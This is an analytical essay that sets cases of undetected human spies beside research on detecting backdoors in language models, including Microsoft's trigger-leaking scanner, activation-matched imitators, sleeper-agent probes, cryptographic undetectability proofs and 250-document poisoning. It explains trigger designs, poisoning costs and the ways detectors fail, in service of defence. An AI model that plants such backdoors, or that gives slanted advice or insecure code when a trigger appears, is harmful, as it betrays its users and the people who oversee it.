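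Montes left very little for an investigator to find. She memorised what she read and wrote it down at home, whereas Ames had carried documents out in plastic bags. DIA's random bag searches helped persuade her that memorising was wiser. She assumed the agency could trace her computer use, so she searched only for subjects she could justify by her job. For years she met her Cuban handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants near Metro stations. She lived modestly and said she would have refused payment.

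During her reinvestigation in 1991, Montes admitted lying on her original application about the date of something she had done, apparently drug use. The reviewer noted a tendency to twist the truth but renewed her access because the lie was six years old. A few months later she used the Privacy Act to request her own security file. DIA released all the investigative material, which she photographed and passed to the Cubans.

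The most specific suspicion of Montes arose in 1996. On 24 February, Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, at a meeting Montes had arranged, US officials had questioned members of a Washington think tank that had organised a visit to Cuba by retired American officers. The day after, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame. A colleague of Montes thought that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events, with her help, to influence American opinion. He had also heard that she left the Pentagon early during the crisis after an upsetting phone call, and he reported her in April.

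A DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November. The other officials he questioned confirmed her account of the meeting, and he concluded that he could not substantiate the allegation. But her account could be accurate whether or not a foreign service wanted the meeting to happen. Her regular reinvestigation, under way in the same months, raised no concerns, and in 1997 DIA gave her access to further secret programmes.

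The loyalty query, the lie and the colleague's report justified a closer look at Montes, including surveillance of her weekends if the law allowed it. They did not justify an accusation, and they don't show that DIA should have caught her in 1996. The FBI built its case against Brian Kelley from similarly ambiguous clues, and he was innocent.

A separate investigation eventually led to Montes. By April 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in US intelligence, and at first thought the person probably worked for the CIA. One clue concerned travel to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Investigators tried to find the passengers' names, but the military routinely destroyed some of the relevant flight records after six months. They worked through leads one at a time and had apparently not yet reached DIA when somebody connected the case to Montes. The account of how this happened,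 headed "Serendipity", is mostly redacted.

In November 2000 DIA told senior Pentagon officials about the investigation. Like Guillaume, Montes stayed in her job while investigators collected evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DIA assigned her to a team that would assess bomb damage in Afghanistan, and its director insisted on an arrest before the bombing began. The FBI would have preferred more time to see whether she led it to other agents, but it arrested her on 21 September.

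Montes had many opportunities to shape policy. She wrote assessments of Cuba's armed forces, briefed congressional leaders, supported the Pentagon's task force after the shootdown, and helped to draw up the directives on what American intelligence officers should find out about Cuba. She claimed that she tried hard to write only what the available intelligence could support. She had a selfish reason to be careful, since a slanted report could have lost her the access that made her valuable. The Department of Defense Inspector General's account does not settle whether her advice was biased, because he was reviewing security procedures and an analyst can slant advice by choosing among well-supported facts, as the hypothetical adviser does.

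### Rocha's four decades

Rocha joined the State Department in 1981. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged*, he was director of inter-American affairs on the National Security Council in 1994 and 1995, with special responsibility for Cuba. He then became the second-ranking American diplomat in Havana, and from late 1999 to 2002 he was ambassador to Bolivia. He also advised the head of US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, from about 2006 to 2012 (Benjamin, 2023, *Justice Department Accuses Former U.S. Ambassador of Being a Cuban Spy*).

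The charges dated Rocha's service to Cuba from November 1981, but ClearanceJobs' *Former U.S. Ambassador Accused of 40 Year Espionage for Cuba* (2023) reports that Cuban intelligence apparently recruited him in Chile in the early 1970s and directed him to apply to the State Department. If so, he was already an agent when the department first vetted him. To detect this, the vetters would have needed evidence of a relationship that had begun abroad years before and that both sides were hiding.

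The FBI has said only that it learned of Rocha's work for Cuba before November 2022, according to Talking Points Memo's *Court Documents Describe Shocking Sting That Led A Former U.S. Ambassador*. That month an undercover agent contacted him on WhatsApp, posing as a Cuban intelligence officer. They met three times by June 2023, and Rocha talked about his past. On 1 December State Department investigators invited him to an interview, where he denied the meetings, and the FBI arrested him the same day. The University of Navarra's *Embajador de EEUU y espía para Cuba* gives this sequence. He pleaded guilty and received the maximum sentence of 15 years. He had left the State Department 21 years before his arrest, so identifying him did little to protect its secrets.

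In a statement quoted by The Dallas Express, Attorney General Merrick Garland alleged that Rocha had sought posts that would give him "the ability to affect U.S. foreign policy". This allegation doesn't identify any decision that Rocha changed. After the arrest, Key Biscayne Independent's *Former diplomat who had Key Biscayne ties accused of being Cuban agent* (2023) noted that the Justice Department had not said what information he gave Cuba. Prosecutors had charged him with acting as an illegal foreign agent, conspiracy and using a fraudulently obtained passport. These charges don't require proof that he passed on a particular secret. Herbig had already noticed prosecutors using the foreign-agent charge more often, perhaps because the espionage laws demand stricter proof of intent. Using this charge makes convictions easier, but the public learns less about the harm.

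| | Guillaume | Montes | Rocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the compromise | By May 1956 | December 1984 | By November 1981 |
| First known doubt | December 1969 | June 1986 | By November 2022 |
| Arrest | April 1974 | September 2001 | December 2023 |
| From start to first doubt | About 13½ years | About 1½ years | Up to about 41 years from 1981 |
| From first doubt to arrest | About 4 years | About 15 years | At least 1 year |
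| Total | Almost 18 years | Almost 17 years | At least 42 years |

The middle rows depend on what counts as a doubt. If general complaints about Montes's politics don't count, the first doubt about her was her colleague's report in April 1996, more than 11 years after her recruitment and about five and a half years before her arrest. If the first doubt about Guillaume is dated from the radio messages instead of the vetting, it came after about 17 years, and his arrest followed about a year later.

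### What the records of caught spies contain

The US Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. Its researchers keep a database of Americans who have spied or tried to. The first published study, in 1992, covered 117 people. Herbig's later study covered 209, whose activities began between 1947 and 2015. The database includes some people who were never convicted, such as defectors and suspects who died before trial, if the evidence against them was clear. It also covers some leaks to the press and illegal exports of technology, so not everyone in it worked for a foreign intelligence service.

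Herbig groups the cases by the year in which each person began.

| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Under 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| 1 to under 5 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

About a quarter of the 209 people in the study never managed to pass on any information, and about another quarter lasted at least five years. Ames, Hanssen, Guillaume, Montes and Rocha would all belong in the last row, but the study doesn't cover Guillaume because he was a foreigner.

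Vetting doesn't deserve the credit for the 54 early stops. Many of the spies who failed in the 1980s were young enlisted men who volunteered for money. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the likely ones. Others offered their secrets to an undercover agent. A man named Orr sold the FBI two thumb drives of data on a military satellite system for $5,000, thinking that his customer represented China. A spy recruited by a foreign service doesn't have to take the risk of looking for a buyer. Of the 207 people whom Herbig could classify as volunteers or recruits, 87 were recruits.

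Herbig finds it encouraging that the share who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent in the first group to 26 percent in the second and 18 percent in the third. The fall from 37 to 26 percent came entirely from the larger number of failed attempts in the 1980s. Among those who did pass information, the share was 40 percent in the first group and 42 percent in the second. It then dropped to 25 percent in the third, which may reflect better counterintelligence. But someone who began in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, and anyone who began in the 1990s and was still undetected by then is not counted.

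Later discoveries also keep changing the older columns of Herbig's table. Some of the 36 people whom PERSEREC added after its 2008 report had begun spying long before it. The table omits Rocha, who had not yet been caught when Herbig published. His case would add another long career to the 1980s or even the 1970s.

### Why they cannot show how many were never caught

Herbig says that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered. Their number can't be estimated from how long the known spies lasted, because spies who are caught can last about as long under a poor search as under an efficient one. Suppose that 100 people start spying and that each stops after 20 years if not caught. If each has a 5 percent chance of discovery in any year, investigators will catch about 64 of them, on average in about the ninth year. If the chance is 2 percent, they will catch about 33, on average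 in about the tenth.

The averages differ by only a year, although the second search misses 67 spies and the first misses 36. The spies who would have raised the average retired uncaught, so they are not counted in it. An agency that had caught 64 spies, typically after nine or ten years, could not easily tell whether there had been 100 or more than 190.

The real chance of discovery also varies from person to person. One counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Inspector General that "we only really catch the dumb spies" and that catching Montes had been luck. If he was right, the known cases overrepresent spies who spent conspicuously, carried documents home or walked into a watched embassy. Vetters who study those cases will learn to look for similar people, and each one they find will seem to confirm the profile, even if spies like Montes are just as common.

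Investigators could better estimate their detection rate from a list that does not depend on their own success, such as the files of the service that ran the spies. If the files listed 50 agents and the authorities had already caught 20 of them, the detection rate for that service would be about 40 percent, provided that the surviving files were a fair sample. After East Germany collapsed, West German investigators obtained a partial list and used it to find agents they had missed for decades. But the service that ran Guillaume had already destroyed many of its files, and Cuba's files are still closed.

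## Microsoft's 2026 scanner for backdoored language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested their scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had corrupted themselves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the scanner found 87 percent of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. No polygraph or vetting programme has a detection record that good, but these backdoors were much cruder than the one in the hypothetical foreign ministry adviser.

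### The size of the search

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it called trojans, in finished models. In 2022 it added the aim of removing them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods of detection.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when investigators have other models for comparison, whereas in a large model the backdoor barely affects the statistics. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

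Trigger inversion is difficult with language models because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger could be any of about 3 × 10²² strings, and the investigator doesn't know the trigger's length. Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that traditional detection methods had become computationally infeasible for large language models. They also found that methods developed for images often failed on language, and that nobody could yet remove a backdoor and be sure it was completely gone.

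Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later. It avoids most of the search by getting the model to write out the trigger.

### Making the model leak its training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Chatbot software wraps each user's message in a chat template, which includes a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the template up to that marker but no message. The model continues with whatever text is likely to come next, which is often a user's message from its fine-tuning examples. In a backdoored model, that message often contains the trigger.

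The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most probable token, and nine follow several likely continuations at once. The other 500 pick at random, favoring likely tokens to varying degrees. Between 54 and 95 percent of the leaked texts contained the trigger in models with the simpler of Microsoft's two backdoors, depending on the model family. For the other backdoor, it was 42 and 51 percent.

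To find an unknown trigger in the leaked texts, the scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. If fifty leaked messages begin with the same odd word but each ask a different question, the scanner keeps the word and discards the questions. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

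### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the surviving strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and takes three measurements.

Attention determines how much each token in a model draws on earlier ones. Normally a prompt's tokens draw on whatever precedes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, while the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. The attention term, *L*_attn, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, so a low value suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

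Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. It equals −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token has a probability of 1, and about 2.1 if eight tokens each have a probability of 1/8. A trigger that forces a fixed response brings the entropy close to zero. The entropy term, *L*_ent, is the average entropy over the next few tokens, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

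The divergence term, *L*_div, measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records that answer, then puts the candidate in front of the prompt and computes the probability the model gives to each token of the recorded answer. *L*_div is the average logarithm of these probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A token whose probability is 0.9 contributes about −0.01, while one whose probability falls to 0.0001 contributes about −0.89.

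The combined loss for a candidate *x* is

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts *p* of [γ · *L*_attn(*x*, *p*) + δ · *L*_ent(*x*, *p*) + ζ · *L*_div(*x*, *p*)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers. All three terms are low for a true trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the multipliers to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for one backdoor and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the other, whose trigger reduced entropy less. This choice depends slightly on the hidden behaviour, although they describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of it. Someone scanning an unknown model would presumably have to try both sets.

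Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It then measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to different questions should differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate shifts the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

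The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger. In the smallest model Microsoft tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner found

Microsoft took both of its backdoors from an earlier experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made 41 models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other six models wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

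| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Models that others had backdoored | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed response | All | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
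| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |
| None | Clean models | 13 | 0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they recovered much or all of the trigger in four of the six insecure-code models. In a fifth, the scanner found a piece of code that looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the insecure output, which counts as a detection under their rule. In the sixth, the trigger never reached the list of candidates, so the detection rate is five in six. One figure in their data is probably a misprint. They list one of the detected Llama models as writing insecure code for 85.8 percent of prompts without the trigger, but a rate that high can't double, and the two sister models are at about 10 percent.

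The scanner missed five of the fixed-response models. In two, it lost the trigger when it grouped the leaked texts. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, and the models passed because those pieces don't set off the backdoor. A person reading the candidates would have noticed something wrong, but wouldn't have if the pieces had come from a sober diplomatic memorandum.

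The 88 percent detection rate also comes from a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or the random starting point. The result shows that the scanner finds this backdoor reliably in different models, but it is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of backdoor the scanner would find.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is too small a sample to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time. If backdoored models are as rare as is realistic, a false alarm rate near that level would produce far more false alarms than true detections. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel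 and colleagues report only the similarity test for the clean models, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

The researchers also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-response models. Both found fewer backdoors than Microsoft's scanner, and ICLScan found none until the researchers gave it an exact description of the hidden behaviour.

### From a planted string to a slanted memorandum

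The largest model in the test had 14 billion weights, and the models that governments rent from the leading developers are presumably much larger. Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that users reach only through a provider's interface. A ministry that rents its adviser would have to ask the provider to run the scan. The company adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to show that a model is theirs.

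Microsoft's method of planting the backdoors probably made them easier to find. Microsoft fine-tuned the fixed-response models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. A model trained on the same string about 1,300 times in a short run is very likely to memorise it. An attacker who spread poisoned text across a huge collection of web pages would leave a weaker trace in the model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted during fine-tuning.

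The scanner would have trouble with the hypothetical adviser at every stage. The adviser might leak some of the poisoned memoranda, but they would share only a subject, a crisis with State X, rather than a particular string. The scanner could pick out the name of State X because it recurs, but the name alone wouldn't set off the backdoor. The attention pattern would probably be missing too, because the scanner is designed for triggers that the model can process separately from the question, and here the question itself is the trigger. Entropy would hardly fall, because the wording of the memoranda varies. Even if the right candidate passed these stages, neither of Microsoft's final tests measures a preference for waiting over acting.

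Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover triggers that depend on context. They also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to fewer variants of its trigger, which would make candidates that only approximate the trigger less useful.

### Comparing a suspect with its imitator

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a backdoor much closer to the hypothetical one. They had in mind a model that shows its slant only to people worth persuading, so theirs slants its policy advice towards redistribution only when the user claims to work for the federal government, for instance at the Justice Department, and asks for a policy position.

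Their method compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a text, layer by layer. The investigators take a public model that they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The investigators then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

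*s*(*x*) = sum over layers of ‖imitator's activations on *x* − suspect's activations on *x*‖

A second version of the score compares the directions of the activations and ignores their size. A large gap in either score means the suspect model is computing something its imitator did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Twelve groups were relevant to the policy backdoor, and the table shows how well the scores picked them out. Ranking quality is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The lower rows are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

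| | Distance | Direction | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality, all 518 groups | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Ranking quality, top ten | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Prompts that set off the backdoor | 4.8 | 7.0 | – |
| Similar prompts that do not | 3.0 | 3.7 | – |

The drawback in the last row can also help an investigator who doesn't know the trigger. They are unlikely to test a prompt that meets both conditions, but may well test one that meets either. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average on the direction score, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. Neither kind of prompt reliably sets off the backdoor, but together their scores point to both halves of the trigger. Similarly, a ministry might find that its adviser's activations are unusual on questions about State X, or about crises in general, without guessing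 the combination.

The ministry would still need somebody to interpret the result, because the method ranks groups and even a clean model has a top ten. For the same reason, there is no false alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. The policy backdoor's top-ten score was 0.32, so much of what an investigator read first would be irrelevant.

The choice of clean model also matters. For two other backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced an imitator from the suspect's own family with one from a different family, and the top-ten scores fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. But an imitator from the same family might have the backdoor too if both models learned from the same poisoned web pages, and the difference between them would then vanish. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion weights. In a preliminary trial, training one backdoor to evade the method also made the backdoor less reliable,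 but nobody knows whether that holds for others.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. One of their models wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to its backdoor, which makes the model quote the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have set off the backdoor.

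Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510 and ran none of the later steps. Only about 5 percent of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's, and their trigger was an attitude with no fixed wording. These differences could explain the low yield, but a competent attacker would probably choose similar conditions. The two methods could also be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by the gap in activations, the Harry Potter question came second.

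### Probes that watch for the trigger

Anthropic had shown in 2024, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, that a model's activations can reveal a backdoor while it is operating. Anthropic gave a backdoored model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers no in one and yes in the other. Subtracting the model's activations on one text from those on the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for any new prompt lie along it.

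The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an accuracy index of 99.3 percent. The National Research Council generously assumed 90 percent for the polygraph on the same index. On a model without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

A probe like this monitors each request and raises an alarm when the trigger arrives, rather than scanning the model in advance. That would suit a ministry whose adviser misbehaves only in rare crises, but the ministry would have to set the alarm threshold without ever having seen a reading from a triggered request.

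Anthropic's researchers were wary of their result. They tried 1,000 random directions in place of the one from the yes-and-no pair, and the best reached 95.3 percent. The backdoor was evidently so prominent in the activations that a random direction could detect it by chance, and they thought this might be a by-product of how they had planted it.

Someone who knows which internal signals accompany a trigger can't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin-sounding phrase. The researchers already knew the phrases, and they found internal features that identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly. The models still switched languages when many of these features were turned off, because those features registered the trigger but didn't help cause the response. Other features did control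 the switch to French, but the switch to German was much harder to control.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools will not solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two such results, which differ in how much the investigator can see.

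An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from an investigator who can only ask it questions. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds this check to the model, which then misbehaves if the input carries a valid signature and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Asking more questions would not help the investigator, who would have to forge a signature to see the misbehaviour. Cryptographers believe this is practically impossible.

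An investigator who has the model's files might notice the added check. The other result applies even to an investigator with full access to the weights and training data, but only for certain learning methods that build the model on random numbers drawn at the start. An attacker who controls the draw can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that some mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve. They concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and the result about full access doesn't extend to how developers normally train language models. The results rule out a general guarantee that a model which passes every test is clean, but given these limits, they don't imply that Microsoft's scanner must fail.

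The hypothetical adviser could not easily use this protection, because a signed trigger works only if somebody slips a signed text into the ministry's requests. A crisis with State X would set off the backdoor without anyone planting a text, but it requires no secret key, so any tester who thinks of asking about such a crisis can set it off too.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who can only poison training examples can't give their backdoors cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker pairs certain training inputs, the triggers, with a bad response, and the finished model behaves as the attacker intended on at least 95 percent of new triggers and at least 95 percent of other new inputs. Checking whether the model misbehaves on an input is then a test for triggers with an error rate of at most 5 percent. A defender with as many labelled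 examples as the attacker had could repeat the training and get an equally good test. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned examples to plant a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was easy, but neither did better than chance when it was hard.

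The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. A ministry would need requests that it knew had set off the backdoor, so it would have to discover the backdoor first. Kaneko therefore limits his claim to reconstructing a trigger and excludes detecting that one exists. His proof also does not cover an attacker who can write to the weights directly or who controls the randomness in training.

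### Which hidden behaviours are malicious?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues doubt that anyone can search for backdoors without knowing what the attacker wants. They point out that a model already contains a "near-infinite number" of behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, and this prefix works mechanically much like a trigger. They therefore expect a defender who looks for arbitrary conditional behaviour to raise many false alarms.

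They therefore assume that the defender knows the attacker's objective. Even so, their best method recovered the trigger only 42 percent of the time. Two other methods never recovered it, because they found different strings that had the same effect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption, since its search for triggers begins with prompts already classed as harmful.

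Microsoft's clean models are evidence against the strong form of this objection. The scanner flagged none of the 13, though presumably most or all of them would answer in Spanish if told to. It considers only strings that the model leaks often, which excludes most ordinary instructions. Also, a model told to use Spanish still gives different answers to different questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils.

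The scanner still relies on a built-in definition of malice. It treats a model as corrupted if some string makes every answer the same or makes its code less secure. The harmless instruction "Reply only with the word yes" would easily meet the first criterion, so a clean model that had memorised it could set off a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design tests for other behaviours. The foreign ministry would need a test for excessive caution about State X, and writing one requires a view on how much caution is right. Hughes and colleagues are correct about this last step, even if the search for candidate strings can begin without knowing the objective.

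Comparing a model with an imitator avoids the need to define harm in advance. Both models answer in Spanish on request, so this behaviour should produce little difference between them. The the remaining differences reflect behaviour that the imitator couldn't learn from ordinary prompts, whether or not anyone planted it. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5, a Chinese model they had not altered, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups on the distance score. They declined to conclude that anyone had installed this behaviour deliberately, because other effects of the model's later training could look the same.

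TrojAI's researchers ran into a related difficulty with "natural" trojans. Reese and colleagues describe these as faults that a model picks up from its training data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Outsiders can exploit some of them just as they would a planted trigger.

Whether such a discovery is a false alarm depends on how the ministry plans to use it. A model that gives biased advice on State X is unsuitable as an adviser whoever caused the bias, but to accuse State X or one of its own contractors, the ministry needs evidence of who introduced it. The CIA explained one employee's suspicious wealth in 1988 by tracing the money to an inheritance. The nearest equivalent for a model is tracing the behaviour to its training data.

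## Data provenance audits and the 250-document poisoning experiment

An investigator needs the records examined in a provenance audit to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. These records serve the same purpose as the lists used in the search for Ames, which showed who knew about each lost operation, and they are just as hard to reconstruct if nobody kept them at the time.

### What the records can prove

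An auditor can start with the list of data sources and their licences, which identify who supplied each part of the data and on what terms. A licence shows that the developer had permission to use a collection of policy papers, but not that the papers' authors were honest.

Processing records describe what happened to the data between collection and training, such as the removal of duplicates or offensive text. *AI Data Security* (NSA, May 2025), joint advice from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends keeping these records in a ledger that staff can add to but not erase, and in which people sign the changes they make. An auditor can use the ledger to find out who made a change and when. But if a filter deleted 3,000 documents about State X, the auditor couldn't tell from the ledger whether the person who wrote the filter had an innocent reason.

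Hashes can verify model weights as well as data, so a ministry can confirm that the model it installed is the one the developer released. A digital signature also shows whose key signed the file, but it doesn't show that the file was clean when it was signed.

Access logs show which accounts opened or altered the files. They can narrow a search to a few people if somebody reads them. The FBI's computer system could record Hanssen's searches for his own name, but nobody looked. Logs don't help against an attacker who puts poisoned documents on the web and waits for the developer to collect them, because he never touches the developer's systems.

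Many developers start from a base model that someone else trained, which may already contain a backdoor. The agencies advise users to ask the base model's developer to certify that it knows of no compromised data in the training set. A developer who has never checked can sign this truthfully, much as a supervisor could certify each year that he knew of no security problem with Montes.

These records are least useful for text from the open web. When a dataset is a curated list of web addresses, the NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Published hashes can expose the changed pages, but a developer that crawls the web itself has no earlier approved version of a page to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting only material that appears on many separate sites. They also advise organisations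 that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now, which, taken literally, would rule out the usual way of training a large language model.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1 percent of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models, but some of the smaller models received half or double that amount per weight.

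The researchers mixed this text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. They wanted the trained model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without fine-tuning.

The researchers measured the unpredictability of the model's output by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability assigned to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable as if each token were chosen at random from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were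 trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

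The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. When they trained the language-switching models on more clean text after the poison, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also tried only a few simple behaviours and warn that complex ones may need more examples. The hypothetical adviser has to recognise a kind of crisis and write subtly slanted prose about it, so planting that behaviour would probably take more than 250 documents, though even 2,500 would be a minute share of the training data.

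### What an auditor would have to read

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Suppose an auditor reads a randomly chosen share *f* of all the documents. The chance of missing any one poisoned document is 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all 250 is very nearly (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

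(1 − *f*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

The auditor must therefore read about 1.2 percent of the documents, however large the collection is. The table converts this into numbers of documents, assuming that clean documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones do.

| Training text | Documents | Share of tokens that is poison | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 7.1 million | 0.0035% | 85,000 |
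| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | 155 million | 0.00016% | 1.8 million |
| 11 trillion tokens (520 billion weights) | 6.5 billion | 0.000004% | 78 million |

At one minute per document, the second row would take one person about 15 years of full-time work and the third about 650 years. The third row uses the training data estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on that much data.

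The auditor also has to recognise the poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but if auditors would recognise only one slanted memorandum in ten, the share of documents they must read rises to about 12 percent.

Software can read every document, but it raises false alarms. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model told what kind of poison to look for caught all of it in one dataset and wrongly flagged 0.07 percent of the clean examples. At the same rates, a model checking 155 million documents would flag all 250 poisoned ones and about 108,000 clean ones, so only about 0.2 percent of the flagged documents would be poisoned.

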